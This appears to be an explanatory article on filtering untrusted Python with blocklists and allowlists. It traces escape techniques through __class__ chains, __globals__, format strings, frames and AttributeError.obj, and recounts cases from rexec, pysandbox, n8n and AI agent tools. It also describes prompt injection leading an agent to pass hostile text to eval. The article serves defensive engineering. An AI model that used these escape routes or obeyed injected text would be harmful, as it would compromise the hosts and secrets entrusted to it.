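# Blocklists and allowlists for sandboxing untrusted Python code

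## What untrusted Python code can reach

Many programs run Python code that came from someone else. A teaching site runs its students' exercises, a data tool runs its users' formulas, and an AI agent writes and runs short scripts to answer questions. Such code is untrusted because its author, whether a person or a language model, may be mistaken or hostile. A sandbox limits what running code can read, change or contact. An escape occurs when code inside a sandbox gains access that the sandbox should have denied. Many sandboxes begin with a filter that checks the code before it runs. The filter may use a blocklist, which forbids listed dangerous things and allows everything else, or an allowlist, which permits only listed harmless things. How well either works depends on what Python code can reach once it is running.

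### A calculator inside a server

PraisonAI is a framework for building teams of AI agents. Before version 4.6.40, it included an example server whose agent could call a tool named `calculate`. The tool passed a string such as `12 * 7` to Python's `eval` function and returned the answer. But `eval` runs any Python expression, not only arithmetic, and here it ran inside the server's own process. The server also accepted network requests without a password. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47391* (2026), an entry for this flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, rates its severity 9.8 out of 10.

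The fuller account, OSV's *PraisonAI's unauthenticated A2A official example can reach real LLM-driven `eval()` tool execution*, describes a test in which the tester sent the server a message asking the agent to use its calculator. Google's Gemini model passed the tester's text to the `calculate` tool, and evaluating it wrote a file to the disk. The finding covers the example and servers that copy its pattern, not every PraisonAI installation. PraisonAI kept a list of tool names that it counted as dangerous, but `calculate` was not on it.

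Two weeks earlier, the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE had published *CVE-2026-44717* (2026), on a mathematics service for language models that also passed expressions to `eval`. The flaw has the same severity score, and version 0.1.1 fixes it. As late as May 2024, Python's documentation pages on `eval` and the related function `exec`, which runs whole programs, carried no warning, as DanielRuf (2024) pointed out after reading a blog post on code injection caused by generative AI. The pages now warn that both functions execute arbitrary code, according to the copy of the change at remotebranch.eu.

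### What the host has to protect

The calculator was unsafe because it ran in the server's process. A process is a running program together with the resources that the operating system has given it, which according to the Python documentation's *Execution model* include memory, file handles, sockets (its network connections) and environment variables. The operating system keeps processes apart from one another, but it doesn't separate the code inside a process, and even separate threads share all of these resources. An expression that `eval` runs in the server's process can therefore use any resource the server can.

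Secrets are probably the most urgent worry, because they are small and easy to steal. Servers often keep passwords and access keys in environment variables. In the PraisonAI test, the key for the Gemini service was in the environment of the process that evaluated the expression. The code can also read or write any file that the server's account can. This can be worse on a developer's own machine. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, a paper on confining the code that AI agents run, note that an agent's commands run alongside the developer's source code and SSH keys, which give access to other machines. If the code can read a key and open a network connection, it can send the key to someone else.

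Untrusted code can also exhaust processor time and memory without any special access. In *Extending subinterpreters with sandboxing capabilities*, a discussion among Python developers, someone proposed building a sandbox into the interpreter. One reply was a two-line loop that builds a list of numbers twice as long on each pass. By the thirty-first pass, the list would hold over a billion numbers. The loop imports nothing and calls only `range` and `list`, which most filters would allow.

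Untrusted code that runs in the same process as an application can also alter the objects the application is using. The application may then keep running and give wrong answers.

### From text to execution

CPython, the standard Python interpreter, compiles a program into bytecode, a compact form of the program, before running it. Debian's *compiler.md*, a copy of the design notes for CPython 3.14, describes the steps. CPython splits the program's text into tokens (words, numbers, punctuation) and parses them into an abstract syntax tree. It turns the tree into a sequence of instructions, optimises them, and emits the bytecode, which a loop inside the interpreter then executes.

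The syntax tree, or AST, is the stage that most filters use. Take the line `n = len(order.items)`, which counts the items in an order. Python's `ast` module prints its tree like this:

```
Module(
    body=[
        Assign(
            targets=[
                Name(id='n', ctx=Store())],
            value=Call(
                func=Name(id='len', ctx=Load()),
                args=[
                    Attribute(
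                        value=Name(id='order', ctx=Load()),
                        attr='items',
                        ctx=Load())]))])
```

Parsing turns each construct in the line into a node of a named type without running the code. `Call` is the function call, `Attribute` is the lookup of `items` on `order`, and each `Name` is a variable, marked `Load` if the line reads it or `Store` if the line sets it. The parser drops spacing and comments, so a filter doesn't have to handle them.

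A filter can act at several points on this path. It can search the raw text before parsing, which is easy but crude. A search for `eval` also matches a variable named `medieval_towns`, and refusing harmless code because of such a match is called a false rejection.

A filter can walk the syntax tree and stop the program before compilation. According to *ast* in the Python documentation, Python's `compile` function accepts a tree as well as text. The host can therefore compile the same tree that it checked, or change the tree first. A filter can also inspect the compiled code, which carries arrays of the program's names and constants, although the optimiser has rearranged the code by then.

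Other checks happen while the program runs. The host program can supply a guard, a function that decides whether an operation, such as reading an attribute, may proceed. The operating system can also refuse system calls, the requests a process makes to open a file or a network connection. This is process isolation, in which the operating system, a container or a virtual machine enforces limits from outside the language. A refused system call fails no matter which Python construct led to it.

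healeycodes' *Running Untrusted Python Code* describes a small version of process isolation. For each piece of code the service starts a new Python process, which places limits on itself that it cannot later lift, and only then runs the code. The limits cover system calls, processor time, memory and the size of files. In *Extending subinterpreters with sandboxing capabilities* one developer put the case for this order of things in a line: "Run the Python process in a sandbox, don't run a sandbox in Python".

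### Names, built-ins, imports and attributes

A syntax tree contains the names a program uses, but Python works out what they refer to only during execution. When a function mentions a name, Python looks for it first among the function's own variables, then among those of any enclosing functions, then among the module's global names, and last among the built-ins. Built-ins are the functions and types available without an import, such as `len`, `open` and `eval`.

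An example in the Python documentation shows that Python looks up a name when the code runs. A program sets `i` to 10, defines a function that prints `i`, and then sets `i` to 42. Calling the function prints 42. Similarly, if an earlier line assigns another function to the name `len`, the same `Call` node in the tree above calls that function instead. To permit only calls to the built-in `len`, a filter must also forbid assigning to that name.

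The host has some control over which names the code can use. Both `eval` and `exec` accept a dictionary of global names, and Python finds the built-ins through its `__builtins__` entry. If the host replaces the full set there with a few harmless functions, referring to `open` by name raises a `NameError`, although the function itself is still in memory.

When a program first imports a module, Python finds the module, creates a module object, stores that object in a cache, runs the module's code to fill it, and binds the object to a name in the program. According to the Python documentation's *The import system*, the built-in function `__import__` and the library function `importlib.import_module` can start this process too, without an `import` statement. Calls to these functions appear in a syntax tree as `Call` nodes, so a filter that refuses only `Import` and `ImportFrom` nodes misses them.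 A typical server has also loaded the modules for files and network connections long before any untrusted code arrives, and they stay in the cache even if the filter refuses all imports.

Every value in Python, including numbers, functions and modules, is an object whose attributes a program can look up while it runs. Some attributes have ordinary names, like `items`. Others have double-underscore names, which Python reserves for its own use, such as `__class__`, which leads from a value to its type. Introspection is a program's ability to examine its own objects, classes, functions and call frames (the records of functions in progress). Debuggers and testing tools depend on it, but it also means that sandboxed code may reach a powerful object without ever using that object's usual name.

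### Blocklists and allowlists

A blocklist permits everything except the items on it, and an allowlist permits only the items on it. They differ in how they treat something nobody anticipated. For example, Python 3.14 introduced template strings, which added two new node types, `TemplateStr` and `Interpolation`. A blocklist of node types from the year before lets both through, while an allowlist of the same age refuses them until somebody adds them.

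Either rule can apply at any of the levels above:

| Level | Example of a blocklist | Example of an allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Refuse code that contains `eval` | Accept only digits, brackets and `+ - * /` |
| Syntax-tree nodes | Refuse `While` and `ClassDef` | Accept only arithmetic, comparisons and constants |
| Names | Refuse `open` and `exec` | Accept only `len`, `min` and `max` |
| Attributes | Refuse `system` and `popen` | Accept only `items` and `price` |
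| Imports | Refuse `os` and `socket` | Accept only `math` and `json` |
| System calls | Refuse calls that start a program | Accept only writes to the output |

Even the allowlist of digits and arithmetic signs lets untrusted code keep a processor busy for a very long time, because `**` is Python's power operator and code can chain powers, as in `9**9**9`.

A filter that parses code into a syntax tree can still be a blocklist. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent writes the Python programs that surround a language model. Its filter, AST-Guard, parses each program and rejects it if it imports `os` or `socket`, calls `open` or `getattr`, or uses an attribute such as `popen`. The paper calls this a whitelist in one place, and separate instructions for each type of task do list allowed imports, but the bans in AST-Guard itself make it a blocklist. For mathematics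 tasks, Mukherjee and Tanjim lift the ban on `eval` so that programs can evaluate expressions. AST-Guard cannot check the structure of an expression inside a string, because the string is a single `Constant` node in the tree.

The same confusion may have contributed to a vulnerability in Semantic Kernel, a framework for building AI agents. Microsoft (2026) reported that the framework's search feature built a small Python function from text supplied by a model and ran it with `eval`. The code first parsed the function into a syntax tree and searched it for dangerous names, then ran the function with the built-ins removed. Microsoft's researchers still got it to start a program on the host by using introspection and names missing from the blocklist. The fix in version 1.39.4 allows only certain node types and function calls, and no bare name except the function's own parameter, but it uses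 a blocklist for attributes.

Sandboxes commonly combine blocklists and allowlists. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about medicines by writing short programs. Its filter has a blocklist of nine node types, including `While`, `Lambda` and `ClassDef`, and an allowlist of four modules: `json`, `math`, `re` and `statistics`. A proxy object between the program and the host's data acts as a guard, rejecting lookups of names such as `__class__` at run time. *STELP* (2026), a system for running model-written programs, has an allowlist for grammar and built-ins, and also blocks calls to `exec` and `eval` and any loop that begins `while True`. Calling either system simply an allowlist or a blocklist would obscure how each level treats unlisted items.

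### Mistakes, attackers and steered models

Whether a filter is good enough also depends on where the bad code comes from. Much of it is honest error, such as when a student forgets to end a loop or a model writes a script that empties the wrong directory. Such code isn't written to evade the filter, so a rough filter with a time limit can be useful. *STELP* bans `while True`, which seems sensible for catching mistakes because people and models usually write endless loops that way. The ban alone would not stop someone who wanted an endless loop, since there are many other ways to write one.

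Python's own protections are mostly designed to prevent honest mistakes. In *Extending subinterpreters with sandboxing capabilities*, one participant explained that the language follows a principle of "consenting adults" and assumes that the developer is trustworthy. The example was Python's read-only view of a class's attribute dictionary. Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, had written that its purpose was to prevent accidental updates, not to provide absolute safety.

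A hostile author can read the filter's rules, or guess them from its error messages, and keep trying until something passes. Wang and Zheng's tool limits memory by counting what a process asks for, which they consider enough for buggy code. They regard cgroups, the Linux kernel's resource controls, as stronger against code that tries to exhaust the kernel's memory. They treat the appearance of a command named `curl`, a common download tool, only as a warning sign, because an attacker can rename the tool or write another.

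Prompt injection is text in a model's input, perhaps in a web page or a file, that makes the model follow an outsider's instructions. An attacker can therefore control the code a model produces even when the application's developer and user are both honest. In Microsoft's demonstration, which used a hotel-finding agent, the hostile text reached `eval` in place of a city name. Microsoft concludes that developers must treat any tool parameter a model can influence as attacker-controlled input. Code from a company's own model therefore needs the same defences as code from a stranger, at least wherever outside text can reach the model.

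Untrusted code can also do damage without escaping the sandbox. If it has access to both private data and a network connection, it can send the data out without breaking any of the sandbox's rules. Wang and Zheng argue that confining a single process cannot prevent this, because a legitimate step often needs private data, a network connection and untrusted text together. They propose splitting the task into stages with different permissions, so that the stage that reads untrusted text has no network access.

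## Why a list of forbidden names fails

Forbidding the names of things that open files doesn't stop Python code from opening files, because a program can reach an object without writing the object's name. Building a small blocklist and then trying to repair it shows how.

### A blocklist in three steps

Suppose a website lets users submit short Python scripts that summarise their data. The site gives each script Python's `statistics` module and `average`, a function from the site's own code. The site's owner wants to stop the scripts from accessing files, the network and the site's own objects.

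The owner's first filter searches the text of each script for words such as `eval`, `open`, `import` and `__class__`. But Python has a built-in function, `getattr`, that takes the name of an attribute as a string, and a script can put a string together while it runs:

```python
attribute = "__cl" + "ass__"
print(getattr(3, attribute))
```

This prints `<class 'int'>`, the class of the number 3, although the word `__class__` appears nowhere in the text. Adding `__cl` to the list would block this script, but another could reverse a string or build one from character codes. A script can also disguise names in the code itself. According to Python's language reference, the parser converts names to a standard Unicode form, so `open` in the full-width letters of Japanese typesetting is the same name as `open` in ordinary letters, but a text search for one won't find the other.

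Searching the syntax tree instead would solve the Unicode problem, since the tree holds names in their standard form. It wouldn't solve the problem of assembled strings, because in the tree the second argument of `getattr` is only a variable. So the owner gives up on searching for words and takes the dangerous functions away. The second filter runs each script with a reduced set of built-ins that lacks `getattr`, `type`, `open`, `eval` and `exec`. Attribute lookups written with a dot don't need any built-in, though:

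```python
print((3).__class__.__class__.__name__)
```

This prints `type`. The class of 3 is `int`, and `int` is itself an object whose class is `type`. The script has recovered one of the functions that the owner removed. Deleting an entry from the dictionary of built-ins removes only one name for a function and leaves every other reference to it intact. A class also links to its parent classes and subclasses, so a script that starts with the number 3 can follow these links to many other classes in the process.

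The site's own function offers another path. A function written in Python keeps a reference to the global names of the module that defined it, because it looks names up there when it runs. A script can follow the same reference:

```python
print(average.__globals__.__class__.__name__)
```

This prints `dict`. The dictionary holds everything the site's module has defined or imported, which on a real site might include a database connection.

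The third filter refuses `import` statements and removes `__import__` from the built-ins as well. That stops a script from importing anything itself, but the modules it already has did their own importing earlier. When one module imports another, the imported module usually becomes an attribute of the first:

```python
print(statistics.math.__name__)
```

This prints `math`, a module the owner never gave the script. Access to `math` is harmless, but the same kind of lookup also works for imported modules that can do damage.

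### Routes without underscores

The snippets so far rely on a few properties of Python. An object can have any number of names, and a program can assemble names from strings. Objects link to their classes, and functions link to the modules that define them. Modules stay in memory after they are imported. The owner might refuse any attribute that starts with two underscores. That would stop the scripts that use `__class__` and `__globals__`, but not access to `statistics.math`.

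Text formatting gets round the new rule as well. The `format` method fills the gaps in a piece of text, and the text can ask for an attribute of the value that goes into a gap:

```python
print("{0.__class__.__name__}".format(3))
```

This prints `int`. The syntax tree contains one attribute lookup, of `format`, and a string constant. The lookups of `__class__` and `__name__` happen inside the formatting code while the script runs. Python's newer f-strings are safer in this respect because the parser turns their expressions into ordinary nodes that a filter can check. `format` returns only text, so a script can use it to read a secret from an object but not to call the object.

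Exceptions and call frames give a script live objects. When an error occurs, Python attaches a traceback to the exception, and the traceback refers to the frames of the functions that were running. A frame holds a function's variables and global names, and refers to the frame of the function that called it. In a sandbox that shares the host's process, the chain of callers usually leads back into the host. A generator, which is a function or expression that produces values one at a time, has a frame too:

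```python
numbers = (n for n in range(3))
print(numbers.gi_frame)
```

The output begins with `<frame`. None of the attributes that connect tracebacks, frames and callers (`tb_frame`, `f_back`, `f_globals`) starts with an underscore, so the list's owner would have to know about each one and add it by hand.

### Restricted mode and the change in Python 2.2

Python once included a sandbox. The manual's chapter on it, *Restricted Execution*, describes a trusted supervisor that runs untrusted code in a "padded cell" with limited permissions. The `rexec` module set up the cell, and the `Bastion` module controlled access to the supervisor's objects. `rexec` kept a list of unsafe built-in functions to leave out.

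The interpreter itself enforced part of the scheme. An older edition of Python's *Restricted Execution* explains that the interpreter checked whether a piece of code had the standard `__builtins__` object. If the code had a different one, the interpreter put it in restricted mode and made some attributes unavailable, including `func_globals`, the older name for the link from a function to its module. So Python's developers already knew about that route and had closed it in restricted mode.

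Then Python 2.2, released in December 2001, introduced "new-style" classes, which merged Python's built-in types with programmer-defined classes. A year later, Pedroni (2002) showed in *known obvious thing or bug (rexec)?* that restricted code could change the attributes of a new-style class, although Python blocked the same change to an old-style class with the message that classes were read-only. Restricted code could therefore alter a class that trusted code had passed to it, and the trusted code would go on using the altered class.

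Guido van Rossum (2002), replying in the same thread, wanted to remove the whole feature. He feared that someone would think it was secure and use it to protect real data. When another developer argued that changes as large as the new classes would be rare, van Rossum answered, "Every change is a potential security hole". Three weeks later, in *Deleting rexec.py and Bastion.py*, van Rossum (2003) announced that the next releases would disable both modules because nobody had the resources to repair them. He wrote that earlier versions also had known holes, but those from Python 2.2 were much bigger.

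*recec & Bastion ?*, a later mailing-list exchange, gives an example. Restricted mode let code read certain files but not write to them. With new-style classes, code could call `type` on a file object it already had to get its class, then use the class to create a new file object without that restriction. Hylton (2003), in *rexec.py unuseable*, thought such holes arose because developers had designed Python's newer features without taking `rexec` into account.

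Some projects had relied on `rexec`. The PostgreSQL database let its users write database functions in Python, and without a restricted mode its developers might have to allow only administrators to do so. In *Expect problems with PL/Python and Python version 2.2.3+ & 2.3+*, van Rossum said he was sorry but preferred to say openly that no secure restricted mode existed. The alternative was to go back to Python 2.1.3.

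### Tav's patch and pysandbox

In February 2009, van Rossum told Python's developers that a programmer called Tav wanted to revive restricted mode (van Rossum, 2009). Tav believed that only three attributes still leaked: the one that lists a class's subclasses, and the two that lead from a generator to its frame and its code. A six-line patch would close these leaks. Benjamin Peterson doubted that anyone should promise to maintain such a patch, since later versions of Python would surely introduce new ways around it. Martin von Löwis thought the patch harmless, but he wanted someone to produce a design explaining which attributes needed restricting and why, since the existing set looked arbitrary to him.

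Late on 23 February, Tav then invited other developers to break a small sandbox built on these ideas. By early the next afternoon, Stinner (2009), in *Python jail*, had declared it broken and blamed the blocklist approach. Stinner's examples of overlooked dangers included `isinstance`, `str` and `TypeError`, which hardly anyone would think to forbid. In *Python jail*, tav (2009) disagreed, arguing that each hole had been trivial to fix, but conceded that the list would now also have to cover frame attributes.

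Stinner thought the idea was promising enough to continue, and released a sandbox called pysandbox in June 2010. Coghlan (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, recalled that the project began as an attempt to prove the sceptics wrong. Stinner (2011), in *Python jails*, explained that it used one allowlist for built-ins and another for modules, but a blocklist for object attributes.

In *The pysandbox project is broken*, Stinner (2013) describes connecting pysandbox to a chat bot on a French Python channel, where people mainly used it to look for holes. After three months, someone found that a script could change the dictionary of built-ins, and so change functions that the sandbox depended on. Stinner blocked the dictionary methods that allowed this. Right afterwards, someone made the same change with a dictionary's `__init__` method, so Stinner blocked that too.

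Seven months later, Stinner removed the time limit, which didn't work on long calculations inside Python's C code, and blocked `__bases__`, a class attribute that could crash the interpreter. Stinner had to unblock `__bases__` on Python 2.5 because of a different bug.

In 2013, pysandbox was one of the targets in a security contest, and contestants found two holes in less than a day. The first was in `compile`, the built-in that turns source text into bytecode. Python quotes a line of source code when it reports a syntax error, and contestants used this to read files they weren't supposed to see. The second involved context managers, the objects that a `with` statement uses to clean up after a block of code. If the block fails, Python passes the context manager a traceback, and contestants followed its frames back to the host's global names.

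Stinner fixed both holes and then gave up the project. He took the `compile` hole as proof that a sandbox inside CPython couldn't work, since blocking `open` achieves little if an unrelated function can read files indirectly. A reviewer would have had to check essentially the whole interpreter, whose two main directories then held over 126,000 lines of C.

Only the context-manager hole is clear evidence against blocklists. Since pysandbox had an allowlist for built-ins, `compile` must have been on it. The `compile` hole therefore came from allowing a function without knowing everything it could do. An allowlist leaves fewer things to review, but somebody still has to review them properly.

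The growing list of bans also made pysandbox unpleasant to use. Stinner found that each release made it harder to write Python inside the sandbox, and that scripts couldn't do much beyond simple arithmetic. Companies had asked about using pysandbox on their websites, but the *pysandbox* project page now opens with a warning that it is "BROKEN BY DESIGN".

### The 2016 challenge

In April 2016 another programmer, Jon Ribbens, asked Python's developers to break a new sandbox. It combined an allowlist of 23 modules with a replacement for `getattr` and a check of the syntax tree. In the first replies, Stinner told Ribbens not to waste time. Fijalkowski (2016), in *Challenge*, agreed and recalled trying to talk Stinner out of the same approach years before.

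Ribbens thought a sandbox would be safe if its allowlist were short enough, with no built-ins, generators or `lambda` functions, and only single expressions allowed. Stinner (2016), in *Challenge*, replied that the visible part of a sandbox is tiny compared with the code behind it. The `str` type alone depends on about 20,000 lines of C. Stinner needed only a few minutes to find that `format` could look up `__class__`, but said this wasn't a full escape.

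Two more serious findings followed the same day. The first used `update_wrapper`, a library function that copies attributes from one function to another. Ribbens had replaced `getattr` inside the sandbox, but `update_wrapper` still used the original, so a script could use it to fetch a hidden attribute. Stinner (2016) then pointed out that an object often keeps its attributes in a dictionary, `__dict__`. A script that obtains this dictionary can read an attribute by looking up a key, which appears in the syntax tree as a dictionary lookup instead of the attribute access that the filter checks for.

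D'Aprano (2016), in *Challenge*, gave the best defence of continuing with Ribbens's sandbox. The sandbox lets a script call string methods, not run arbitrary C code. Whatever `isdigit` does internally, it returns true or false, and a script can't use that answer to reach the host's names. Python had 44 public string methods at the time, so Ribbens could check each one, block any that returned something dangerous, and fix any holes people found later. Operating systems have exploitable bugs too, and people don't conclude from one bug that the design is hopeless.

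Much of D'Aprano's argument seems right. Counting the C code behind a type exaggerates the danger when the type offers only a few operations with simple results. D'Aprano also treats a hole as something to repair, as people do with other security software. But the argument works only if someone can finish checking the permitted operations. Someone could check all 44 string methods, but they would have to notice that `format` reads attributes even though it returns only a string. Nobody can check every attribute of Python's objects, and a blocklist permits any attribute that its author didn't think of. The argument therefore supports a short allowlist much better than it supports a blocklist.

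D'Aprano also allowed for one exception. A bug in the C code behind an otherwise harmless method could let a script corrupt memory, even if the method returns only a simple value, and checking names can't rule that out.

### n8n's Python Code node

n8n is a platform for automating business tasks. Its users build workflows from ready-made steps called nodes, and the Code node runs a script that the user writes. An earlier version ran Python through Pyodide, a build of Python for web browsers and JavaScript servers. That version had a sandbox bypass, CVE-2025-68668, which let users run commands on the host. According to Corgea's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node*, n8n offered a new Python runner from version 1.111.0 as the more secure option, and made it the default in version 2.0.0.

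The new runner has a multi-layered filter, which the security company JFrog examined in January 2026. According to Nehorai (2026), *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape*, the default settings permit no imports, even from the standard library. A blocklist removes 22 built-ins, including `eval`, `open`, `getattr`, `type`, `object` and `vars`. Another check searches the syntax tree for dangerous imports, calls and attributes.

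The list of 22 is thorough enough to include `copyright` and `credits`, which exist to print notices. *Task runners*, n8n's documentation page for these settings, gives a default list of only 18, which leaves out those two as well as `help` and `license`. The longer list also bans names that legitimate scripts use. A script can't call `hasattr` to check whether an object has an attribute. It also can't define a class, because that requires the banned function `__build_class__`.

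JFrog's researchers got past all this with text formatting and exceptions. They reported the flaw, CVE-2026-0863, together with a more severe one in n8n's separate filter for JavaScript expressions. Formatting let their script look up attributes that the filter would have refused in ordinary code, but it returned only text. Since Python 3.10, when an attribute lookup fails, the resulting `AttributeError` includes the object on which it failed, in an attribute called `obj`, so that error messages can suggest the correct spelling. Together, the two features gave the script the objects themselves, as the banned `getattr` would have.

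NVD's *CVE-2026-0863 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says that any logged-in user with basic permissions could exploit the flaw. It could give that user control of the whole n8n installation, or only of a separate container if the administrator had set one up. Five more advisories about the Python node followed in the next five months:

| Flaw | Published (2026) | Severity | Cause, where published | Fixed in |
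|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-0863 | 18 January | 8.5 | Text formatting combined with exception handling | 1.123.14, 2.3.5, 2.4.2 |
| CVE-2026-25115 | 4 February | 9.9 | Not published | 2.4.8 |
| CVE-2026-27494 | 25 February | 7.1 (v4) | Too little restriction on certain built-in objects | 1.123.22, 2.9.3, 2.10.1 |
| CVE-2026-42234 | 4 May | 7.1 (v4) | Not published | 1.123.32, 2.17.4, 2.18.1 |
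| CVE-2026-49444 | 16 June | 8.5; 7.1 (v4) | Improper input validation, without detail | 1.123.48, 2.21.8, 2.22.4 |
| CVE-2026-56777 | 16 June | 5.0; 5.3 (v4) | Syntax-tree check bypassed, exposing the names in the runner's own module | 2.25.7, 2.26.2 |

The scores marked "v4" use a newer version of the scoring system, so flaws with scores in the sevens aren't necessarily less severe than January's flaw, which scored 8.5. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026) gives scores for one flaw under both versions, and they differ by more than a point.

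The public records give too little detail about causes to blame the list of 22 names for all six flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25115* (2026) covers the most severe of the six and classes it only as a failure of a protection mechanism. OSV's *CVE-2026-42234* (2026) says that a user could escape the sandbox and run any code in the runner's container, but not how. NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail* is a little more specific, attributing the flaw to insufficient limits on access to built-in objects, which let an attacker read files or run commands.

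VulnCheck's *n8n* classifies the last one as an "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs", a standard category of software weakness that covers blocklist failures. The attacker reached the names in the runner's own module. The website owner's function `average` exposed its module in much the same way, although the advisory doesn't say which Python feature exposed the runner's. The damage was smaller than in the other cases. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-56777* (2026) mentions disclosure of the runner's environment variables, and only where an administrator had turned off the setting that hides them.

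The advisories for the last two flaws carry the same date, but updating to fix CVE-2026-49444 didn't necessarily fix CVE-2026-56777. According to GitLab's *GHSA-jwm3-qcfw-c5pp* (2026), the second flaw affected every version before 2.25.7, so an administrator who had moved to 2.22.4 because of the first was still exposed. n8n's developers kept repairing the flaws, as D'Aprano would have advised, but they have also stopped relying on the filter alone. n8n's *Set up task runners* now tells administrators to run the code in a separate container.

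### Every route and one route

The objects in a Python process form a graph, with an arrow from one object to another wherever an operation leads from the first to the second. The operation can be an attribute lookup, a function call or a failed lookup that raises an exception. Untrusted code starts at the few objects the host gives it and must never reach certain others, such as the function that opens files.

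A blocklist works only if it blocks at least one step on every path from the objects the code starts with to the forbidden ones. To be sure of this, the defender has to know every path, while an attacker needs to find only one that the defender missed. Even an author who had an independent 99 per cent chance of thinking of each of a hundred paths would have only about a 37 per cent chance of thinking of them all.

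The best argument for a well-made blocklist is that many escape routes pass through the same few places, so a single rule against attributes with double underscores blocks a large number of them. But the routes in the 2013 contest and in CVE-2026-0863 depended on ordinary-looking names such as `tb_frame` and `obj`, or on lookups that the syntax tree doesn't show.

New versions of Python add attributes that code can follow from one object to another. New-style classes added some in 2001, and `AttributeError` gained an `obj` attribute in 2021. Python's developers made these changes to make the language more consistent or its error messages more helpful, and had no reason to check them against another program's list of forbidden names. A host could avoid surprises by staying on one version of Python, but it would eventually stop getting security fixes.

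n8n's blocklist was out of date from the start, because Python 3.10 was already several years old when n8n introduced its new runner. The danger was also public knowledge by then, since a flaw disclosed in 2024 in RestrictedPython, an older tool for running untrusted Python, had leaked information through the same `obj` attribute. Nehorai presents the n8n flaw as a case of a language changing after a filter was written, but that describes restricted mode better than n8n.

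The alternative is to start with nothing and allow only what the code needs. In 2014, when someone offered another sandbox in van Rossum's 2009 thread, Chris Angelico compared the two approaches. He said that people who start with all of Python and remove the dangerous parts are "doomed to miss something". In his view, people who start with nothing and add features can build a safe evaluator for numbers, strings and lists, but turning it into a language anyone would write applications in is a gigantic job.

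## Writing an allowlist over the syntax tree

To see how to build an allowlist over the syntax tree, suppose an online shop lets its staff write short formulas about a list of prices:

```python
sum(x * 1.2 for x in prices if x > 10)
```

This formula adds 20 per cent to every price above 10 and totals the results. For prices of 5, 20 and 30 it gives 60.0, because it skips the 5 and raises the other two to 24 and 36. The shop wants to run formulas like this one without letting their authors do anything else on its server.

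### Listing the node types

Whoever writes the filter should first collect formulas that the staff actually need. Two lines of Python then list the node types in each one:

```python
tree = ast.parse("sum(x * 1.2 for x in prices if x > 10)", mode="eval")
print(sorted({type(node).__name__ for node in ast.walk(tree)}))
```

The example uses 12 node types. `Expression` is the root of the tree, and `Call` is the call to `sum`. `GeneratorExp` and `comprehension` make up the loop, `BinOp` and `Mult` the multiplication, and `Compare` and `Gt` the test. `Constant` covers the numbers 1.2 and 10, and `Name`, `Load` and `Store` cover the variables. The grammar in the Python 3.14 documentation defines 113 node types, so a filter that accepts only these 12 rejects the other 101, including imports, attribute lookups and function definitions.

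The author needs to collect node types from more than one formula, because each operator has its own type. A formula with `>=` instead of `>` needs `GtE`, and one that subtracts a discount needs `Sub`. The author can safely add closely related operators like these before anyone asks for them. The power operator `Pow` and the left-shift operator `LShift` should stay off the list unless a real formula needs them, because they can produce enormous numbers from a few characters. To estimate how often the finished filter rejects valid formulas, the author can set aside some of the collected formulas and test the filter on them.

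### Names, calls and attributes

A list of node types is too coarse, because `Name` covers `open` as well as `x`. The filter also needs to list the names a formula may read, the names it may set and the functions it may call. The example reads `sum`, `prices` and `x`, sets `x`, and calls `sum`. A real filter would probably let staff choose their own loop variables, as long as these don't start with an underscore or reuse a name the shop has supplied.

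If the allowlist grows to include statements, checking `Name` nodes won't find every name. The syntax tree stores some names as plain strings, including the function name in a `FunctionDef` node, the `j` in `import json as j`, and the `e` in `except ValueError as e`. A filter that protects `sum` by checking only `Name` nodes would miss a function definition that replaces it.

The filter must also distinguish reading from setting for other nodes. Suppose the shop adds `Subscript` to the list so that formulas can read `prices[0]`. Python also allows `prices[0]` as the loop variable of a generator expression, which overwrites the first price on every pass. `Store` is already on the list because `x` needs it, so the filter must separately check that every `Subscript` node is used only for reading.

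The author then has to decide which attributes to allow. Refusing all of them is simplest, and it works for the shop because its formulas don't use any. If a job needs a few, the host can often offer a function instead, such as `upper(name)` in place of `name.upper()`. Otherwise the filter can list permitted attribute names, but this is weaker than it looks because the tree contains an attribute's name and not the type of object it belongs to. For example, `get` looks up a key when called on a dictionary, but `requests.get` fetches a web page. Listing `get` permits both if the code can reach both objects.

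### A short checker

The remaining steps are to limit the formula's length and nesting, and to compile the tree that passed the check:

```python
import ast

NODES = {
    ast.Expression, ast.Call, ast.GeneratorExp, ast.comprehension,
    ast.BinOp, ast.Mult, ast.Compare, ast.Gt,
    ast.Constant, ast.Name, ast.Load, ast.Store,
}
READ = {"sum", "prices", "x"}
SET = {"x"}
CALL = {"sum"}

def depth(node):
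    return 1 + max(map(depth, ast.iter_child_nodes(node)), default=0)

def check(tree):
    nodes = list(ast.walk(tree))
    for node in nodes:
        if type(node) not in NODES:
            raise ValueError("refused: " + type(node).__name__)
    for node in nodes:
        if isinstance(node, ast.Name):
            allowed = SET if isinstance(node.ctx, ast.Store) else READ
            if node.id not in allowed:
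                raise ValueError("refused name: " + node.id)
        if isinstance(node, ast.Call):
            if not isinstance(node.func, ast.Name) or node.func.id not in CALL:
                raise ValueError("refused call")
    if depth(tree) > 12:
        raise ValueError("refused: nested too deeply")

def run(formula, prices):
    if len(formula) > 200:
        raise ValueError("refused: too long")
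    tree = ast.parse(formula, mode="eval")
    check(tree)
    names = {"__builtins__": {}, "sum": sum, "prices": prices}
    return eval(compile(tree, "formula", "eval"), names)

print(run("sum(x * 1.2 for x in prices if x > 10)", [5, 20, 30]))
```

This prints `60.0`. The length check has to come before parsing because, as the Python documentation warns, parsing a large or complex enough string can crash the interpreter. The example is seven levels deep, so a limit of 12 leaves some room. A formula limited to 200 characters can't nest very far anyway, but the depth limit becomes important once a filter accepts longer programs.

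The `names` dictionary supplies an empty set of built-ins because `eval` would otherwise add the full set. The checker already rejects every name outside its lists, so the empty set matters only if the checker has a bug.

`run` compiles `tree`, the same object that `check` examined. If it passed the original text to `eval` instead, Python would parse the text again, and the results might differ. For example, a Python file can declare its own character encoding, which CPython follows. A filter that always reads the file as UTF-8 may therefore check a different program from the one CPython runs.

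### What passes and what doesn't

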